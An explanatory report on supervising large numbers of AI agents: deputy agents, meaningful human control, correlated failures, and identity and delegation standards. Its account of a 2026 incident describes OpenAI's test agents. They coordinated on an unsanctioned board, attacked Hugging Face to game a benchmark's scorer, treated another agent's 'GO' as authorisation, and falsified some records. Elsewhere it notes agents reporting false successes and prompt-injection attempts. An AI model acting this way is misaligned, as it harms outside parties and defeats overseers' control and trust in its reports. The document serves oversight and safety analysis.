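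Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to halt them "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. For an agent, the safe state is not always obvious. If the traveller stops her agent after it has paid for the flights but before it has booked a room, she has flights but nowhere to stay. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work when agents take irreversible actions or operate in unfamiliar situations. This is a good reason to make reversible actions the default, even though a room with free cancellation usually costs more.

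### Deputy agents

Even with good limits, an owner will want to know what her agents have been doing. If each of the million actions adds 2,000 tokens to the record, as in the earlier example, one day's record has two billion tokens. That is far more than she can read, but a deputy agent could read it for her, report what matters and pass on her decisions.

The deputy probably won't read everything either, because reading the whole record once would cost about $16,000 a day on Fable or $2,000 on Haiku. If each agent instead sends a 200-token report, the deputy can read all 1,000 reports for less than $2 on Fable and write a page that its owner can read in three minutes.

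That saving depends on the agents' reports being true. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied cases in which an agent reported success without completing the task. When allowed to flag 10% of runs, the best language model found only 13% of these false successes, compared with the 10% that random flagging would have found. A simple statistical detector found 72%, though half of its flags were wrong. A newer model might do better, but where possible it is safer for a deputy to check the result directly, for example by looking for the traveller's name in the hotel's booking system instead of judging whether her agent's report sounds right.

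### What makes supervision meaningful

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments wanted a person to stay in charge but had no precise account of what that required. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that a person's presence alone guarantees little if the system works at a speed and scale beyond human ability. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions that any system under such control must meet.

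The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. If those reasons or facts were different, the system's behaviour would have to change accordingly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the condition with a program that labelled photographs as wolves or huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. Its answers were usually right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

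The tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who meets two requirements:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have.
- The same person understands that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Everyone means well, but no single person meets both conditions.

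There is a good case that the research leader from the earlier example is in control, even though she has a thousand agents and reads only her deputy's summaries. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow any number of technical levels between a person and the final effect. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that their theory bases control more on how far a machine's behaviour follows a person's reasons than on whether the person operates it. If she tells the deputy that students come first, and the agents then stop turning students away, they are following her reasons even though she never sees an appointment. The deputy may even improve her control, because it can count a week's refusals by type of visitor, which she would not have time to do.

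Limits can also help meet the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a lane to itself. Similarly, an agent that can only make reversible bookings will meet fewer situations that require good judgement.

The opposing view is that the deputy only moves the problem, because the research leader can misunderstand the one agent that reports to her just as she could have misunderstood a thousand. Mitchell and colleagues hold that a human in the loop is a solution only if that person "can independently see into the loop". The research leader sees only what the deputy shows her, so if it leaves out the refused students, she has no reason to ask about them. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes the same difficulty for people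 who operate automated weapons. They know only what the system reports, and the way it presents information can bias their decisions. Baum and colleagues, who favour supervision through standing rules, admit that written rules and regular inspections can create an illusion of control.

The first view is more convincing about tracking and the second about tracing. Agents can follow a person's wishes through a deputy, but she cannot know that they do if the deputy is her only source of information. She also may not understand how the deputy fails, while its developer may understand that but know nothing about her students. The same gap exists between the programmers and the commander.

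She can close part of the gap by checking the deputy's reports against the original record. Suppose she spends an hour each day comparing 20 randomly chosen pieces of finished work with what the deputy told her. If the deputy misreports one in 20, she has a 64% chance of noticing on the first day and more than 99% within five days. If it misreports one in 1,000, her chance of noticing within five days is below 10%. She can also test tracking directly by changing one of her rules and checking in the record whether the agents' behaviour changes. With these checks, she can reasonably let the deputy handle work that she could undo. To guard against rare mistakes that she could not undo, she still needs limits that the deputy cannot change.

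## Failures that arise when many agents act at the same time

Many agents can cause harm together even if each one passes its own checks. They can all make the same mistake, overload a service they share, trigger reactions in one another, or cooperate when nobody wanted them to. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart jointly attacked another company, and OpenAI took more than a week to find out.

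### Why checking agents one by one is not enough

Testing an agent alone shows how it behaves when no other agent reacts to it. In real use, an agent's context often includes what other agents have just written, bought or changed. Reid and colleagues point out that agents that pass every individual test can still fail as a group, and that such failures often take many rounds of interaction to appear. A short question-and-answer test will miss failures that take that long to appear.

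One recommendation is to test the whole group in an isolated copy of its working environment, starting with a few agents and adding more. Testers would also introduce faults, such as contradictory search results or an agent that stops responding, and see whether the group recovers. But testing just the 499,500 pairs among a thousand agents, at one minute each, would take 347 days of running time. Testers also have to repeat each run because the same starting point can lead to different results. The agents' behaviour may change again once they are in use.

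### Shared errors

Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, because they share its weights and often have similar instructions.

Suppose 1,000 agents each fail 0.1% of the time. If their failures are independent, an average of one is failing at any moment, and more than five fail together less than 0.1% of the time. If they always fail together, all 1,000 are failing 0.1% of the time and none the rest of the time. The middle column of the table assumes that a tenth of each agent's failures come from a cause that affects all the agents at once.

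| | Independent failures | One tenth shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number failing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the time when none is failing | 37% | 41% | 99.9% |
| Time per year when all 1,000 are failing | Practically none | 53 minutes | 8.8 hours |

In all three cases, a test of any single agent would show that it works 99.9% of the time, but the consequences for the owner are very different. One person can deal with faults that occur one at a time, but when all 1,000 agents fail together, no working agent is left to notice the problem or take over.

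Having several agents vote on a decision reduces errors only if the agents don't all make the same mistakes. If three agents are each wrong one time in a thousand and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong as often as a single agent.

Running agents on different models prevents fewer shared errors than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between highly accurate models from different companies.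 In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

These agreement rates cover only questions that the models got wrong, so they don't show how often a whole group fails together. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring that in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and recorded which tests each program failed. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed.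 When all the programs came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. In a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs that people had written independently also tended to fail on the same inputs.

A formula gives the number of independent forecasters that a group of N agents is worth, if the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones):

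effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 between agents running the same small model. At that correlation, a group of ten or 1,000 agents is worth only 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation between different models was 0.40, which makes ten agents worth 2.2 forecasters and 1,000 worth 2.5. Much of the similarity came from the stage of training that steers models towards answers people prefer. However, the questions were built around common misconceptions, which probably raised the correlations.

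Larger models may be no more independent of one another than smaller ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because even excellent forecasters will all be wrong in the same direction when something surprising happens. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting the companies or model families in a group can overstate its diversity. Owners should instead compare which mistakes the models make.

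Shared judgements can cause harm even when each decision is defensible. Kim, Garg and colleagues' hiring experiment simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. With 20 firms ranking people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of that agreement is legitimate, since human recruiters would also agree that some applicants don't suit a job. But an applicant whom the models misjudge has few other chances of an interview, and no single firm can see this from its own list.

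### Overload of a common resource

Agents can exhaust a shared resource even if each uses only a reasonable amount. Suppose a hotel website can answer 50 requests a second, and 1,000 agents each check it once every half hour. If the checks are spread evenly, the site gets one request every 1.8 seconds. If all the agents check exactly on the half hour, the last one waits 20 seconds. If each agent also repeats its request every five seconds until it gets an answer, and the site works through every request in order, the site receives 2,500 requests instead of 1,000 and needs 50 seconds to clear them. Starting the checks at random times would have prevented this jam. A limit of ten requests per agent would not have, because no agent sent more than four.

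The problem is worse when agents compete for something that can run out. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or an environment that pollution can damage. With neutral instructions, the models usually depleted the resource quickly, although they could have sustained it indefinitely. An owner can tell her agents to hold back, but other people's agents may take what hers leave. Reid and colleagues therefore think whoever runs the shared environment has to enforce restraint, for example with quotas, prices or an automatic slowdown when total use gets too high.

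An overload can be the first visible sign of a different problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that occurred on July 4, 2026, when sustained activity by agents knocked out an internal service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day and rebuilt the service, but the people in charge did not yet understand that many agents had been using it to communicate with one another.

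### Chains of reaction

When one agent's output becomes another's input, a small disturbance can grow. Suppose thousands of people have agents that look for the cheapest electricity contract. One supplier lowers its price slightly, and all the agents switch to it within minutes. The supplier can't serve them all and raises its price, so the agents move to the next cheapest supplier, which then has to raise its price too. Each agent has done what its owner wanted, but together they have made prices unstable for everyone.

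Financial markets have already had failures of this kind. Automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, which briefly wiped about $1 trillion off the value of US shares. Those programs were much simpler than today's agents. Reid and colleagues expect similar feedback to spread to ordinary markets as more buyers and sellers use agents. They suggest compulsory delays before transactions take effect, and automatic pauses like those on stock exchanges. An offer could expire during the delay, as it could while an agent waits for a person's approval.

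False information can spread in the same way. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit organisation Sage, agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them that it wasn't real. The agents ran on different models, but this was not enough to stop the error. A record of who had created the file, and from what source, might have stopped it.

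Some chains start with an attack, in which someone writes instructions into a web page or message in the hope that an agent will follow them and pass them on. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found 506 such attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, the forum for agents.

Whether a chain dies out can depend on a small difference in the agents' reliability. Suppose each agent that follows a malicious message sends it to three others. If agents follow such messages 30% of the time, each one passes the instructions on to 0.9 others on average, and the chain stops after reaching about ten agents. If they follow them 40% of the time, each one passes them on to 1.2 others, and the chain can keep growing until few new agents are left. Tests of single agents would show a moderate difference between the two cases, 70% resistance and 60%.

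### Coordination that nobody planned

Agents can also cooperate when their owners want them to compete or the law requires it. For example, two sellers might use agents to set prices. Each agent finds that the other matches its price cuts, which leaves both earning less, and also matches its price increases. After enough rounds, both keep prices high without having exchanged a message, and customers pay more.

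Pricing software can raise prices across a market, and according to Reid and colleagues, this has happened at German petrol stations. After stations in local markets with two or three competitors adopted such software, their margins rose by about 36%. The software did not use language models, but language models have behaved similarly in simulations. Any shop is free to raise its prices, so the pattern is visible only when someone compares prices across sellers. The sellers have little reason to look for it because they profit from the higher prices.

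### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of unplanned coordination began at OpenAI on July 8, 2026, when the company started a new round of tests of its models' hacking ability, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Many ran a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

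The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent coordinated much of it and, while active, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Some took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. The agents also interfered with one another, and a few refused to take part. OpenAI describes one agent that noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. It stopped, but continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, treating that message as authorisation although no person had given permission.

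The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

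OpenAI was slow to notice, even though all the agents were running on its own systems:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| July 4 to 8 | Agents overload the shared service; OpenAI rebuilds it, which also erases the board |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new board |
| July 11 to 13 | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
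| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible |

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) attributes the delay to inadequate monitoring. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning but had not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what had happened.

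The incident is therefore weaker evidence than the petrol prices against checking agents one by one. Many of the agents' actions were clearly forbidden, and OpenAI found that its usual automatic review would have flagged a lot of them. Checks on single agents could have revealed that something was wrong, though they might not have shown that hundreds of agents were working together. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever it trains or tests models this capable with tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

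METR's account also has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had to rely heavily on AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", to analyse about 1,300 extremely long records of agents' runs. About 7% of the records they evaluated contained entries that the agents had falsified, all on a small scale. The inquiry mainly covered July 7 to 13, so it did not examine how the behaviour had developed during training or how OpenAI had responded.

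By mid-October 2026, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June.

### Two ways of classifying the risks

Reid and colleagues sort failures by who can prevent them. They distinguish systems where one organisation controls every agent, systems where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments such as the internet, where no one is in charge. An agent's safety depends more on other organisations as it moves further from its owner's systems. For example, a company can set the message formats its own agents use, but it can't make outside agents use them.

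*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three kinds of failure, starting from the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals can harm one another (conflict), and agents can cooperate when they should not (collusion). The report also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, lack of trust, new abilities or goals that emerge in groups, and weak security.

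| Failure | Reid and colleagues | Hammond and colleagues | Controls that Reid and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents misread one another's messages | Miscoordination | Miscoordination | Fixed formats and shared definitions |
| Copies of a model make the same error | Propagation and contagion | Network effects | Different models; answers given before seeing the others' |
| Agents use up a shared resource | Strategic and incentive failure | Conflict | Quotas, prices and automatic slowdowns |
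| Reactions feed on themselves | Infrastructure and environment failure | Destabilising dynamics | Delays and automatic pauses |
| Pricing agents stop competing | Strategic and incentive failure | Collusion | Monitoring of prices across sellers |

The two classifications largely agree on what can go wrong. Hammond and colleagues cover a wider range of topics, including military uses, threats and extortion, and mostly suggest directions for research. Reid and colleagues give organisations more that they can use today. They also include failures of governance, such as oversight saturation and records that investigators can't link across companies.

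The July incident fits neither scheme neatly. Hammond and colleagues associate collusion mainly with competitive settings such as markets, but OpenAI's agents had no reason to compete. Reid and colleagues introduce collusion only when several organisations are involved, and collective goals only in open environments, yet both appeared among agents that a single company controlled. Their classification is more useful for identifying who can respond than for predicting where each failure will occur.

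### From one company's agents to everyone's

Millions of personal agents probably would not carry out the same attack. OpenAI's agents ran with reduced safeguards and were allowed to do a very large amount of reasoning, and many had impossible tasks. They also shared a service through which they could find one another. In later tests, OpenAI's models were over 100 times less likely to compromise the company's systems when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Agents with different owners also have different tasks, so the Lisbon traveller's agent would gain little by helping a stranger's agent cheat on a test.

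These differences reduce the risk from each agent, but not necessarily the total risk. If a behaviour becomes 100 times rarer per agent while the number of agents grows 100-fold, it happens as often as before. Separate ownership does not guarantee that agents act independently either. The German petrol stations had separate owners, and millions of people may use agents that run on the same few models. If a company releases a faulty new version of a model, every agent that uses it may get the fault on the same day.

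The greater difference is that failures among separately owned agents are harder to investigate and stop. OpenAI had records of its agents' actions, could stop their runs and could withdraw the research model from use. Separate owners can each see only what their own agents did. A model's developer sees more but, as Anthropic has found, often can't tell which requests come from the same agent. Reid and colleagues propose that organisations share incident reports and pool data to look for patterns across many agents. On the open internet, however, no one is responsible for collecting such data, and it is unclear who would have the legal authority to halt agents on many platforms at once. Reid and colleagues' analysis also leaves out dealings between consumers' agents, which could become very common if each person has hundreds of agents.

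The services that agents use may be best placed to notice a problem. If a million agents each send one strange request to a bank, the bank sees all of them, while each owner sees at most one. Hugging Face likewise disclosed the July intrusion three days before OpenAI's own alert. A service can slow or block such requests by itself, but it can warn the owners only if it knows whose agents sent them.

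## Identifying agents and recording whom they act for

When one of a million agents sends a harmful request to a website, tracing the request to a person requires records of which agent sent it, who or what gave that agent its task, and which person the task ultimately came from. Most websites lack even the first of these records. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against online fraud, studied agent sessions in the third quarter of 2026. Of the sessions it classed as legitimate, 97.7% carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented (Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*).

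### Where the link is lost

Suppose a hotel's website receives 40 bookings from one agent, all paid for with stolen card numbers. The chain behind the bookings runs from a person to the person's account with an agent company, then to an orchestrator, a subagent and a tool. The hotel sees only the last step and has to trace the others from there.

| Link | What usually connects the two | How the link gets lost |
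|---|---|---|
| Website to tool | An internet (IP) address | The address changes, or many users share it |
| Tool to subagent | A login or access key | Several agents use the same one |
| Subagent to orchestrator | The agent company's log | The company kept no log or has deleted it |
| Orchestrator to account | A login with the agent company | The person runs the agent without such a company |
| Account to person | An email address or payment details | The person gave a false name |

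The link between a subagent and its orchestrator is especially easy to lose. When a person lets an app use one of her accounts, the service often issues the app an access credential under a standard called OAuth 2.0. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that such a credential belongs to a single service. It can't show that an agent that defrauded one hotel also defrauded another, or which agent created a subagent.

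When people run downloadable models themselves, there is no agent company to ask whom the agents act for. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests that cloud providers could help with large deployments, because thousands of agents use a noticeable amount of computing. A single agent on a home computer would not use enough to be noticed.

### Identifiers for running agents

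A model's name doesn't help trace an agent, because a million agents may run the same model. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues therefore propose an identifier for each agent instance, meaning one copy with its own user, tools and history. Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that developers of internet standards have not always separated the identity of a piece of software from that of one running copy.

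A web request from an AI agent could carry an identifier as an extra line of text. Designers still have to decide which actions need an identifier (perhaps purchases but not searches), who can read it, and whether it points to a particular agent or only marks the sender as an AI. The identifier could also link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's tools, permissions, developer and user.

An identifying number alone would prove little, since another agent could copy it. To prevent this kind of impersonation, the agent's software can sign each request with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who copies the identifier without the secret key can't produce a valid signature.

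The identifier then has to lead to a person or company. Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for confirming the identity and linking it to the agent. The link does not have to be public. Anyone can read a car's licence plate, but looking up the owner requires access to a register. A trusted intermediary could keep a similar register for agents and open it for a criminal investigation, as internet providers do with their customer records.

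Independent certifiers could also vouch for an agent, for example by confirming that a person regularly reviews its actions. This works only if they check properly. TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often carried out no checks, and one study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified sites.

### Signed delegation

Knowing who owns an agent does not show that the owner allowed it to book a room. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed three signed credentials to cover both points. (Engineers call these tokens, but they have nothing to do with the tokens of text that a model reads.)

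- A user credential identifies the person. It comes from the service she logs in with.
- An agent credential identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- A delegation credential, which the person signs, refers to the other two. It states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a website can check whether she has withdrawn it.

The description of the agent can prevent harm as well as help with tracing. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's own password. The portal gives it a patient's whole file, including a video from a specialist, but the agent can read only text. It makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it didn't use all the information. If the portal had received a description of the agent's limits, it could have prompted a person to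 watch the video.

South and colleagues consider ordinary language too ambiguous for enforcing permissions. They suggest that a person describe the permissions in ordinary language, for example that an agent may edit the files of one project but not its financial folders. A model would translate this into exact rules, which the person would check and ordinary software would enforce.

### One delegation through three levels

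*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends signed delegation to agents that pass work to other agents. The paper is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The existing standard can list the agents in a chain, but not the limits each one set for the next.

Under the draft, an authorisation server adds a signed record whenever one agent delegates to another. The record names both agents and gives the time and limits of the delegation. The delegating agent can also sign the record, which prevents the server from inventing a delegation and the agent from denying one. Each delegation can pass on the same authority or less, but not more.

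The table shows how this could work for the Lisbon traveller.

| Agent | Authority comes from | What it may do | Spending limit | Expires after | May delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The traveller | Search for and book flights, hotels and museums | 1,200 euros | 1 day | Yes |
| Hotel agent | The orchestrator | Search for and book Lisbon rooms with free cancellation | 400 euros | 15 minutes | Yes |
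| Booking agent | The hotel agent | Book one named room for the chosen dates | 380 euros | 5 minutes | No |

When the booking agent sends its request, the hotel's website makes these checks:

1. The server's signatures are valid.
2. The records connect, so that each agent received its authority before passing it on, and the last one named is the agent making the request.
3. No step widened the authority.
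4. No permission has expired, and nobody has withdrawn one.
5. The request is within the booking agent's limits.

If malicious text on a web page causes the booking agent to request a 900-euro suite, the request fails the fifth check. If the hotel agent tries to give the booking agent access to the traveller's email, the server rejects the attempt because the hotel agent does not have that access itself.

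However, each check covers only one chain, so the checks can't enforce a limit on combined spending. Ten booking agents with 380 euros each would all pass, though together they could spend 3,800 euros. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called Bounded Agents that also records a session's history and budget and rejects forbidden combinations of actions.

Liu and colleagues recommend a maximum of five delegations in a row. This would hardly limit the number of agents. If each agent delegates to ten others, the five levels below the orchestrator contain 111,110 agents in total. Each delegation adds a record of 500 to 1,000 bytes to the request, so the longest chain can add 5 kilobytes. Many web systems accept only 8 kilobytes of such data by default. The request can carry a link to the chain instead, but the website then has to fetch the chain.

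### Withdrawing authority

If the traveller cancels the orchestrator's permission, the permissions of the hotel agent and the booking agent end too. If the orchestrator withdraws only the hotel agent's permission, the flight agent can keep working. The records remain, so an investigator can still see who delegated what.

Some agents work for more than one person. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a method called VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of permission is still valid. If a traveller and her sister share a restaurant agent and the traveller withdraws her permission, the agent can keep working for the sister.

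Withdrawing a permission is harder when the delegation chain crosses company boundaries, because the hotel may not learn of the withdrawal. The hotel could check with the traveller's authorisation server before every action, which takes time, or subscribe to withdrawal notices. Liu and colleagues also recommend that delegated permissions last only 5 to 15 minutes, so that if the hotel misses a withdrawal, the permission still expires within 15 minutes.

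However, short-lived permissions must be renewed often. The hardware of 2027 could support 1.9 billion agents. If each renewed its permission every 15 minutes, servers would have to issue about 2 million permissions a second.

### Agents that live for seconds

An agent's identifier has to stay on record after the agent stops running. A subagent may run for less than a minute, but if it uses a stolen card, the card's owner may not notice the theft until the next monthly statement. If 1,000 agents each start one subagent at every half-hourly check, they create 48,000 subagents a day, or 17.5 million a year.

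A computer can find the record that matches a given booking almost at once, so nobody has to read all 17.5 million records, which would be impossible. At 1,000 bytes each, a day's records take up 48 megabytes. Large numbers of agents are therefore a smaller problem for tracing than for supervision, which requires someone or something to judge what the agents did.

Investigators need a fuller log of an agent's inputs and outputs to find out why it acted. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest that agent companies and tool providers each keep their own logs, because a tool provider sees only the requests it receives. Investigators may have to combine several logs to follow a fault from one agent to another. They also need the companies to keep logs long enough, which conflicts with what many customers want. Some model providers promise business customers not to log their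 inputs and outputs, and under one such arrangement Google deleted logs after 72 hours.

### Standards still in progress

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on whether an agent's identity should last for one task or permanently, how to make logs tamper-proof, and how to tie an agent's actions to a human's authorisation (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST is planning a demonstration project that will start with agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it will not help a hotel trace a stranger's agent.

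The IETF's work covers agents that deal with outside services. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in June the group responsible for OAuth took up work on agents that act for users, and that several dozen individual drafts address parts of the problem. It also finds that no standard yet defines an audit trail that can move between companies and show which agent used whose permission for what. In another draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, who include engineers from OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division, explain how to apply or extend existing standards instead of inventing new protocols. Aaron Parecki of the identity company Okta co-wrote both this draft and the delegation-chain draft, so the two approaches are not necessarily rivals.

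Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies also had no unified system for establishing agents' identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Agents and apps without an owner

A perfect record of who created an agent is less useful once that person has left the company or forgotten the agent. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that dormant agents keep their credentials and access to company systems. SoftBank's 20,000 employees had created about 125 agents each by August 2025. If 5% of those employees left in a year, about 125,000 agents would be left without their creators.

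Surveys from 2026 suggest that many companies could not account for such agents. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49% can audit every action an agent takes. Stojan reports that only 26% of the 300 business leaders Arkose surveyed in February were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. These figures show how well companies can trace their agents, so they are only indirect evidence of how many agents have no owner. Arkose also benefits if companies worry about this.

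Company directories can help identify agents. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID automatically lists agents that employees create in two Microsoft products, according to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025). Agents built with other software have to be added some other way. NIST is also considering SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems, which a company could use to remove a departing employee's agents from all those systems at once.

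Permissions are harder to manage for apps than for agents. A booking agent can work with a permission that lasts five minutes, but an app that tracks someone's spending may need access to her bank account for years. A person whose agent builds one app a day could have 365 such permissions after a year. If each expired annually and took 30 seconds to renew, she would spend about three hours a year on renewals and would probably start approving them by habit. Automatically cancelling permissions unused for a month would take none of her time.

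A mistake in Moltbook's own setup left its database open to visitors. An abandoned app with a similar fault can expose whatever it has stored, even after all its permissions to access other services have been cancelled. Someone has to update the app or shut it down, so its record should name a current owner as well as the agent that wrote the app.

### Whether traceable agents make people traceable

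Flanagan objects that identifying agents could expose the people who use them. An airline may already know that someone looked at flights on its website. Her agent's instructions could also reveal that she needs a particular seat because of a medical condition, can't pay more than a certain amount, and is travelling to a job interview that her employer doesn't know about. If services could link all her agents to one another and to her, they could learn far more than they do from tracking her web browsing.

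*Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, warns that governments or agent companies could use records of agents and their users for surveillance, since the companies handle so much of their users' activity. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, also by Chan and colleagues, adds that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and that attackers could use leaked identifiers to find valuable targets.

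One reply is that a website often doesn't need to know who the person is. The hotel needs to know that the booking agent is authorised to spend 380 euros and that the payment is valid. South and colleagues recommend verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that let the holder reveal only some of their contents. The traveller's agent could use one to prove to the website that a real person had authorised the booking, without revealing her name.

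For further protection, her agents could use a different pseudonym with each company, so that the hotel and the airline could not match their records by identifier alone. An intermediary could keep a record linking the pseudonyms to her real name and reveal it only for a good reason and with an independent adjudicator's approval.

These measures only partly solve the problem. The hotel and the airline may still recognise her from matching dates and payment details, and a thief who broke into the intermediary's files could identify everyone at once. Pseudonyms also make attacks harder to detect. If one agent tries a few stolen cards at each of 1,000 hotels, using a different identifier at each, no hotel sees the pattern, and the intermediary sees it only if the hotels report their suspicions.

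Chan and colleagues suggest collecting more information where the risk is higher. In some financial markets, US regulators already collect identifying details about traders who exceed a certain volume. The same approach would let an agent search for museum opening hours anonymously but require a traceable identifier before it makes thousands of bookings.

### Central registries and NANDA

A website that receives an unfamiliar agent identifier needs somewhere to look it up. In a central registry such as Microsoft's, one organisation controls the list and can quickly disable an agent. But each company's registry covers its own customers, and the company sets the terms. Ramesh Raskar, who expects billions or trillions of agents, told Walsh that people could become locked in to one company's agents as they are to one company's phone software.

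Raskar's Project NANDA at MIT proposes a shared index that connects many registries. In *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025), a lookup works as follows:

1. A program sends the agent's name to the index.
2. The index returns a signed record with the agent's identifier, an expiry time and links to further information.
3. The program follows a link to the agent's "AgentFacts", a document of 1 to 3 kilobytes that describes its abilities, its current internet addresses and any certificates from auditors. The program checks the signatures.
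4. The program contacts the agent directly.

An agent may change its address every few minutes, but only its AgentFacts need updating. Raskar and colleagues therefore estimate that the index would need about 10,000 times fewer updates than the Domain Name System (DNS), which matches website names to internet addresses. They limit each record in the index to 120 bytes, so a trillion records would take up 120 terabytes, which fits on fewer than ten large hard disks. Their own example exceeds this limit, since its identifier and two of its three links alone total about 150 characters. Real records would need shorter links or more space.

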